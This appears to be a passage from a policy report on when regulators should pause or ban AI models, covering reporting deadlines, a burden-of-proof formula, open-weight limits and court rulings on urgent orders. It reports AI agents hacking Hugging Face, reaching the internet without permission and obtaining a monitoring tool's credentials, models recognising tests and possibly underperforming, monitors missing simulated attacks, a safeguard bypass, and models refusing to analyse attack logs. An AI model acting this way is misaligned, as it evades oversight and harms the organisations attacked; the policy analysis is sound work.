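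The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Thirty-six people could probably test one model quickly if they dropped everything else. They would struggle to do so if, as in the summer of 2026, they also had to investigate incidents at two companies and read answers from more than 30 developers.

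## How much evidence should be needed to stop a model

How much evidence a regulator should need before stopping a model depends mostly on how much harm the order would do if the model turned out to be safe. With the invented figures used below, a 5% chance of a serious attack is enough to justify a two-week pause, but a year-long ban would require a 58% chance. The regulator also has to get the evidence in time, and current reporting laws would not require anyone to report the prompt in the hospital case.

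### Where warnings come from

| Source | When it usually arrives | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | During training and before release | The developer |
| Government AI institutes | Before release, if they have access | The institute and the developer |
| Outside researchers | During staged release or after general release | Whoever the researchers choose to tell |
| Whistleblowers | At any stage, including training | A manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
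| Incident reports | Usually after harm | A state office or the EU's AI Office |

The earliest evidence comes from the developer's own tests, but outsiders see little of it before release. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, 2025). A regulator that first reads about a danger on release day has no time to act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives the regulator earlier notice, because signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

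Either way, the regulator depends on the developer to write the document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Large developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about risks from internal use, but only every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

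Government institutes can test a model before release, as the US government reportedly did with Fable 5, but in the United States they generally need the developer's cooperation. Outside researchers usually have to wait until they can use the model, but they can be quick after that. Amazon's team got past Fable 5's safeguards within about two days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argued for legal protection for outsiders who test models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

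Employees can report a danger while a model is still in training. SB 53 protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would not be protected, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these late changes.

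It was also unclear at first whose employees the law protected, because it applies only to companies that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), xAI and OpenAI were the only companies publicly known to have done so as of late January.

### Deadlines that start after the harm

SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

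| Rule | Status | Usual deadline | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 10 days for a death, 15 days for serious harm to health or property | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

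The state deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European ones from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the EU code, a developer has five times as long to report a death as a disrupted power grid. This makes some sense, because a failing grid may still be getting worse.

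In the hospital case, a partner finds the dangerous prompt on day 0 and general release follows on day 10. A developer that used all of California's 15 days would report it five days after the release. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the regulator would hear by day 3, and the hours-long process would finish more than six days before release. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days, so if OpenAI had found a danger on the first day and reported it on the last day allowed, California would have received the report two days after the broad release.

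None of these deadlines, including the 24-hour one, would apply to the hospital prompt, because both state laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident". That nearly always means someone has already suffered harm. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A prompt that could be used to attack hospitals, but that nobody has yet used, fits none of these categories.

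California's legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cover only actual harm in response to the bill's opponents. The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

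California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November, about four months after the agents had done the damage, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). State officials now recommend wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

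The reports are reasonably kept confidential, because a good description of a safeguard's weakness also shows readers how to exploit it. But confidentiality can slow down other regulators. California may share a report with the federal government and its own agencies, but its law does not mention other states or foreign governments. New York may share reports with any government body it chooses. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

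New York's law should also help with notification, because each large developer must give the state a main contact and two backups. But its fines are small relative to these developers' revenue. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a large developer that fails to report an incident risks at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

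### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose an official has received a warning and must decide today. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that the order would avoid, and *C* the cost of stopping a model that turns out to be safe. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the stop is needless only if the danger is not real. (If the danger is real, the stop still costs something, which we can subtract from *H*.) Stopping is worthwhile when

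*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, solving for *p*,

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the burden of proof. It goes up as the order becomes more expensive and down as the avoidable harm grows.

Suppose attacks on hospital networks would do $950 million of harm, and every two weeks without the model costs its developer and customers $50 million. A one-year ban lasts 26 times as long as a two-week pause, so it costs $1.3 billion.

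| | Two-week pause | One-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable harm, *H* | $950 million | $950 million |
| Cost of a needless stop, *C* | $50 million | $1,300 million |
| Burden of proof, *C* / (*C* + *H*) | 5% | 58% |
| Expected cost of leaving the model alone, if *p* is 20% | $190 million | $190 million |
| Expected cost of stopping it, if *p* is 20% | $40 million | $1,040 million |

An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real should order the pause and refuse the ban. The evidence is the same in both cases, so whether it is enough depends on which measure it is supposed to justify.

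A short order costs the developer little partly because the regulator can reverse it. If the warning is wrong, the developer releases the model two weeks late and keeps most of its customers. After a year, many would have moved to a competitor, so a year-long ban would probably cost the developer more than 26 times as much as a two-week pause. The same reasoning applies to the English food inspector's three-day closure notice.

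But the harm has to be *avoidable*. A pause prevents an attack only if something changes before the pause ends, such as the developer repairing the safeguard. If the chance of a repair within two weeks is only 50%, the pause avoids half as much harm on average, and the burden of proof rises from 5% to 9.5%. The avoidable harm also shrinks if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. SB 53 partly allows for this by excluding dangers from information that is already public in a similar form. The exception doesn't cover information available only from other AI models, so a developer could not rely on it by showing that its rivals' models write the same attack code.

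### What two weeks of testing can settle

Testers can use a pause to find out whether the danger is real. Whether their results help depends on how good the tests are.

Suppose 100 models draw warnings like the one above, 20 of them are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The tests would flag 18 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 69% chance of being dangerous, which is enough for the one-year ban. Of the 74 models that pass, two (about 3%) are dangerous, so the regulator can lift the pause.

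Suppose that some dangerous models detect the tests and behave safely during them, so that the tests catch only half of the dangerous models. A flagged model then has a 56% chance of being dangerous, just short of what the ban requires. Of the 82 models that pass, ten are dangerous, or 12%, which is still too high to lift the pause. After two weeks of work, officials could justify neither a ban nor a release. Extending the pause would make sense only if a repair was on its way or the testers had a better method to try.

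This is a realistic worry. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

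The experiment measured what models can do when asked. It did not show that they think about this unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. But Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed models' behaviour on safety-related tasks. The real conversations in their own experiment came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can be misleading unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

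A model that recognizes it is being tested might hide a dangerous ability. It might also do something reckless because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real, so a bad result in a simulated office is weaker evidence than it looks.

For dangerous abilities, a failed safety test is much more informative than a pass. A model that writes working attack code in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it doesn't produce such code, it may lack the ability, it may be deliberately underperforming, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Emergency orders depend on evidence of danger, which tests can sometimes provide convincingly. A rule requiring developers to prove a model safe before release would depend on passes, which are less reliable evidence.

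### Arguing about the numbers

The rule needs three estimates, and in a real emergency people would dispute all of them. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic could not agree on what Amazon's bypass proved. But an order that imposes little burden can be justified despite wide disagreement. Suppose officials put *p* at 60% and the developer puts it at 6%. Both figures exceed the 5% needed for a two-week pause, so the regulator can order one without deciding who is right. The year-long ban is justified only if the officials are right.

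Part of the disagreement may be about what criminals would do rather than what the model can do. In the hospital case, testers might be 90% sure that the attack code works. If there is a 10% chance that someone would find the prompt and use it before the developer repaired the safeguard, *p* is only 9%. More testing of the model would not settle the larger uncertainty, which is about the criminals.

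The rule works badly when *H* has no obvious limit. Some people fear that a future model could cause a global catastrophe. If we put the harm at $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the burden of proof for the one-year ban falls to about one in 77,000. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in 77,000 from one in ten million, so a regulator could use the rule to justify banning any new model by describing a sufficiently alarming scenario.

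One way to avoid this is to require a minimum of evidence before the size of the harm counts. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is similar, since it covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". For a stop order, the regulator could have to show a dangerous ability that testers have demonstrated, or at least a specific route from the model to the harm. This could miss a danger that nobody has thought of. That seems acceptable for long bans, but for a pause of a few days the minimum could be very low.

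Officials also have their own interests. If they allow the release of a model that later helps to kill people, they will have to explain themselves to legislators. If they hold back a safe one, the harm is spread across customers who may never find out what they missed. This encourages officials to stop too many models, and dislike of the company might do the same. But they may also be reluctant to act because the developer is an important employer or government supplier, or because they don't want a fight with it. Developers aren't neutral either, since they lose money during a pause and bear only part of the harm from an attack.

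Requiring officials to state their estimates of *p*, *H* and *C* in the order would help, even if some of the evidence has to stay secret. A court or legislature could then check whether the order was proportionate to the regulator's own figures. Over time, it could also check how accurate the regulator's probabilities were. About one in five of the warnings rated at 20% should turn out to be real, and if almost none do, the regulator's next estimate deserves less trust.

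### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary position is that regulators should not wait for proof when the harm could be irreversible, because the only conclusive proof might be the disaster itself. Bommasani and colleagues take a moderate version of this view, arguing that evidence for AI policy should include predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as past harms. This seems right for emergency powers. A regulator that relied on SB 53's reporting rules would hear about most dangers only after they had hurt someone.

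The main objection is that false alarms do lasting damage. A needless order makes people less willing to accept the next one, and it can make the regulator more timid. Possible examples are the European Commission's 18-year gap after the IMS Health case and the stock exchanges' decision after the 1997 halt to make their circuit breakers harder to trip. This damage belongs in *C*, although it is very hard to quantify. It is a reason to set the burden of proof for a pause somewhat higher than 5%, particularly for a new regulator that has not yet earned much trust.

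Governments that act too soon may also entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger against permanent rules than against emergency orders, which expire. Transparency would also make those orders more accurate by giving officials better evidence for their estimate of *p*.

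A false alarm can also take a useful tool away from defenders. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair software flaws. Suppose the model in the hospital case would have prevented $200 million of damage from other attacks during a two-week pause. The cost of a needless stop would rise from $50 million to $250 million, and the burden of proof from 5% to 21%. A regulator with a 20% estimate could no longer justify the pause. It could still justify one that let vetted defenders keep using the model, because most of the extra cost would disappear.

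## What an order can and cannot stop

An order works best against a hosted model, because the provider can cut off access within hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can recover all the copies. A model that only its developer uses is easy to switch off, but outsiders may not learn of the danger until after it has caused harm. If a model is offered from abroad, a government can usually block access only for its own residents.

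### Hosted models

It is fairly easy to let vetted defenders keep a model while everyone else loses it if the provider already knows who they are. Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5, so when the US government approved a list of them on 26 June, the company could readmit only those. A provider can also block one kind of request. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, the older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Blocking a whole country is cruder, but OpenAI did it in Italy in 2023. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in June. The most practical conditions rely on information the provider already records, such as which organisation holds an account.

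Powerful AI systems have no single off button because they run on many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order should therefore name every company that serves the model, or it may leave one of those routes open.

AI agents make a sudden stop riskier, since an agent may be halfway through reorganising a bank's records when its access ends. Some customers can already stop agents more selectively. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. An order could also let running tasks finish, much as the FAA let airborne 737 MAX aircraft land but not take off again. That makes sense only if the running tasks are not dangerous themselves.

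### What customers lose

In June, companies in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost tools they had built into their daily work, according to the trade site MarketScale. The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic kept its other models running. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much worse. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article against compulsory shutdown controls, describes AI agents becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. If that continues, needless stops will do more harm, and regulators will need stronger evidence before ordering a stop.

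Falling back to an earlier model reduces the disruption, but cloudmagazin (2026) notes that the customer's set-up determines whether a withdrawal causes an outage or a smooth switch. A hospital that has tested its software with both versions might change over in minutes. Without that testing, it may find that the older model misreads its forms, and staff would have to check everything by hand.

For a fallback to help, the earlier model must also be free of the danger that led to the order. Of the eight models that matched Fable 5's attack demonstration in Anthropic's tests, five were Anthropic's own, including Opus 4.8. Customers who went back to Opus 4.8 in June therefore kept the ability that had alarmed officials.

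A model from another supplier can also serve as a backup. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack on its systems with Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Companies and attackers alike can run such a model on their own computers without worrying that the developer will withdraw it.

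### Open-weight models

A recall of an open-weight model fails once people have downloaded it, because the developer does not know who has copies and cannot switch them off or repair them. A classifier like Fable 5's would not help, because it is a separate program that anyone running their own copy of the model can leave out. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

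In the hospital case, an order on day 22 was late but still useful, because the model was hosted. If the developer had published the weights on day 10, the same order would have achieved very little.

An authority could still tell download sites and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would hinder people who lack the expensive chips needed to run a large model themselves, though probably not for long. *Open-weight models*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports the organisation's 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

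An order is fully effective only if it comes before the developer publishes the model. Instead of banning publication, a regulator could require the developer to offer a hosted version for a month first, so that outsiders can look for dangerous prompts while the developer can still withdraw the model.

A pause also requires less proof of danger when a release cannot be reversed. The earlier example put the avoidable harm from hospital attacks at $950 million and the cost of a needless two-week pause at $50 million. Suppose that withdrawing a hosted model after release would still prevent 60% of the harm. Pausing the release would then avoid only the other $380 million, and would be worthwhile if the danger had at least a 12% chance of being real (ignoring the cost of the later withdrawal). Open weights cannot be withdrawn after release, so a pause would avoid the full $950 million and the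 threshold stays at 5%.

### How long before an open copy exists

Open-weight models also limit what an order against a hosted model can achieve, because someone eventually publishes one with the same abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

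Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 sets of tests and found that open models trailed by 8–10 months on tests with private questions but only 4–6 months on public ones. Scores on public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

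If the US government had never lifted its June order and Fable 5 had stayed offline, attackers would have lacked a model of its general ability for five months at most. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, 145 days after the order, and the model scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. If the gap in hacking holds, attackers would have lacked Fable 5's hacking skills until about December or January.

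That is still useful time if defenders spend it repairing software, but they may have less than the averages suggest because open models can already do some damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. An order against OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop people from using GLM-5.3 this way.

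### The attack that came before any release

OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the one mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
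| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 8 July | The main attack begins | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks, and Hugging Face stops it | Hugging Face, which does not know the source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and law enforcement, still without a culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI still does not know its own agents did it |
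| 19 July | Another internal alert | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence against its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The July dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings comes from the same report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, a day later than OpenAI does.

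OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the attack to find out that it was responsible. The attack had ended a week before that discovery, so even an order issued and obeyed immediately afterward would have prevented none of it.

The better opportunity to intervene was on 27 June, 11 days before the main attack. Stopping one internal test would have delayed some of OpenAI's research without affecting its customers, so by the previous section's reasoning, very weak evidence would have justified it. But no regulator had that evidence. Even under a law requiring OpenAI to report the alert within 15 days, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered the prototype, because it never reached the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes.

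A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. Its 13-day limited preview ended on 9 July, one day after the attack began. While the public had to wait for the model, OpenAI was free to test it internally with weaker safeguards.

Once someone notices the danger, an internal model is the easiest kind to stop, because the developer normally holds every copy. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. It now requires staff to pause an activity when a monitoring system flags dangerous behaviour, unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

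No regulator is likely to act within 30 minutes. For internal models, a regulator would do better to require this kind of automatic stop in advance and check that it works. Such a stop may not work reliably. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the system missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. OpenAI's agents also obtained login details for one of the company's monitoring tools, so the controls for stopping a model need to be somewhere the model can't reach.

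### Models offered from abroad

The US order in June stopped Fable 5 everywhere because Anthropic is an American company. A French or Brazilian order could have made Anthropic withdraw the model only in that country, though the company could have chosen to go further. The government of the developer's home country can stop a hosted model worldwide, while other governments can mostly just block access within their own borders.

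How well an order works against a foreign company depends on what the company has to lose. In 2023, OpenAI negotiated with the Italian authority because it wanted its Italian customers back, but DeepSeek's developer told the same authority that European law did not apply to it. If a company does not comply, a government can turn to app stores, cloud services or internet providers in its jurisdiction, as Indonesia and Malaysia did to block Grok.

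The bigger weakness is that a country may not be able to block the users who endanger it. A block in Italy can protect Italians' personal data, because it stops Italians from typing that data into the chatbot. It does much less to protect an Italian hospital from an attacker who uses the same model in another country. To prevent that attack, Italy would need the provider or the provider's government to cooperate.

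That cooperation is hardest to get for the strongest open-weight models, because most of them are Chinese. If a Chinese developer is about to publish dangerous weights, only China's government has the power to stop it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could let one government learn sooner what the other knows, but neither could use it to give orders to the other's companies.

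CyberScoop's article argues that foreign governments will hesitate to use American agents if they fear that Washington can switch them off. The June order gave them reason to worry because it cut off allied countries along with everyone else. A government that uses its power over hosted models too freely may drive foreign customers towards open-weight models, which it cannot switch off.

### What a short pause buys

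Two weeks can be enough to repair a fault that engineers already understand. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Anthropic described a new system that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test. It had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The June order led to a new classifier in 18 days.

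These were fairly narrow repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A pause of a few weeks is long enough for a developer to block a known escape route, but too short to work out why its models search for escape routes.

A short pause barely delays the arrival of more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled Anthropic's plan to put off its next pretraining run by six weeks and estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company still makes most of the progress it would have made in those six weeks.

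The group also estimated what would happen if developers had to wait before using each new model for AI research.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
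| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model and, while it lasts, keeps that model from speeding up work on the next. The effect is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

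All these figures depend on one model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland says the waiting periods are highly uncertain. He also thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Even if it were too low by a factor of ten, a six-week delay would gain less than five weeks. An emergency order against a single company might gain even less, because its competitors would keep working.

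Lifland wants a much longer stop, backed by an agreement with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and prefers to slow it down. A two-week emergency order is far too short for what Lifland wants, so an official using one does not have to settle their disagreement.

The official has to estimate how long the repair will take. If the estimate is too short, requiring evidence of progress before renewing the order would help, provided neither the developer nor the regulator can gain by working slowly.

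## How courts treat urgent orders

In March 2026 a federal court in California blocked most of an urgent Pentagon measure against Anthropic, 17 days after the company sued. Thirteen days later, a court in Washington left the rest in force. The two courts applied nearly the same test for urgent cases, and neither had yet finally decided whether the measure was lawful.

### What a company must show to get a stay

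A company that wants relief before the final ruling has to ask for a stay and prove that it deserves one.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the company's case | Arguments serious enough to need a full examination | A strong showing that it will probably win |
| Harm to the company | Serious and irreparable before the final ruling | Irreparable without a stay |
| Interests on the other side | Balance of interests, including the public's | Harm to the government, and the public interest |
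| Who must prove it | The company | The company |

EU courts call the first condition a prima facie case, which here means the company's case against the order, not the regulator's case against the company. The American conditions come from *Nken v. Holder*. When the government is the opposing party, courts treat its interests and the public's as one condition. An American company can also ask for a preliminary injunction, which has a very similar test.

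Many companies fail the second condition because most of what they lose is money. Suppose the order in the hospital case costs the developer $50 million. If the EU's General Court later annuls the order, the developer can sue for compensation, so the loss is not irreparable. The main exception is for a company that would probably collapse, or permanently lose its place in the market, before the ruling. Even then, the court considers the wealth of the whole corporate group. In 2004, the court's president accepted that Microsoft had a serious case against an order to share technical information with rivals, but he refused to suspend the order because Microsoft had not shown irreparable harm.

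American courts start from the same principle, but companies usually cannot recover lost profits from the federal government. For that reason, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable in its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The same lost contract could therefore count as irreparable harm in an American court but not in the EU courts.

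A company can prove irreparable harm and still lose on the balance of interests. In September 2023 the president of the EU's General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reinstated the duty. He agreed that Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the purposes of the Digital Services Act, which a suspension could have frustrated for years.

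For AI models, this balance should depend heavily on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. A court that suspends an order can later reinstate it, as in Brazil, but that cannot undo a release made in the meantime. If the court refuses to suspend the order, the developer loses time and money but can still publish the weights after winning.

The company has to prove all this only when the regulator can issue the order itself. The Irish privacy regulator had to ask a judge to restrict X's use of data, so it had to argue that the restriction was urgent.

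### Acting first and hearing the company later

The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something they have a right to. Courts decide how much of a hearing they need, and when, using *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). An agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a full hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure, partly because he could respond in writing beforehand and get a full hearing and back pay later. It weighed three things:

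- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of extra safeguards

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) applied similar reasoning to dangerous coal mines. Federal inspectors could close a mine at once if a violation put the public in immediate danger or was likely to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators argued that they should have a hearing first, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the law gave inspectors fairly specific criteria and operators a prompt hearing afterwards. An operator could ask for temporary relief and expect an answer within five days. A closure order expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing.

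An emergency power over AI models could copy this arrangement, but the government would still have to show that it had no time to hear the developer first. In the hospital case, the fast process puts an order in force late on day 2, but general release is on day 10. The regulator could give the developer two days to reply without increasing the danger, so a court might reasonably ask why it didn't. If an attacker already had access to the model, the regulator would have a much better reason for not waiting.

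Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, made a similar distinction in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before a hearing, since a warning would let the group move it, but a general appeal to national security does not justify skipping the hearing. Lin relied on an August ruling about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, so a company can win its procedural claim and still remain under the order.

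### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

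At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though some would have up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal letters arrived on 4 March and cited two laws. Congress had required challenges under one of them to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day.

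| Date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic sued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 0 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | 17 | California court issues a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | 30 | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay |
| 27 August | 171 | California court rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | 200 | D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | 218 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

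The D.C. Circuit dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but objected that the government had gone much further. Trump's directive would have stopped the federal arts agency from designing its website with Claude, and Hegseth's would have barred a company from defence work for using Claude in a customer-service chatbot. Lin found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also thought the government had probably denied Anthropic a fair hearing and misused the supply-chain law, which requires officials to consider milder measures first.

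Lin (2026) issued an injunction blocking all three measures before her, but delayed its effect for seven days and did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

By August Lin had the government's full record, which she called "slim". The only explanation in it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned mainly that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government then stopped defending Michael's claim. Two days after writing the memo, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

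This mistake is the best evidence in the case for hearing a company first, because it was about a technical fact that Anthropic could have corrected at once.

### The same dispute in Washington

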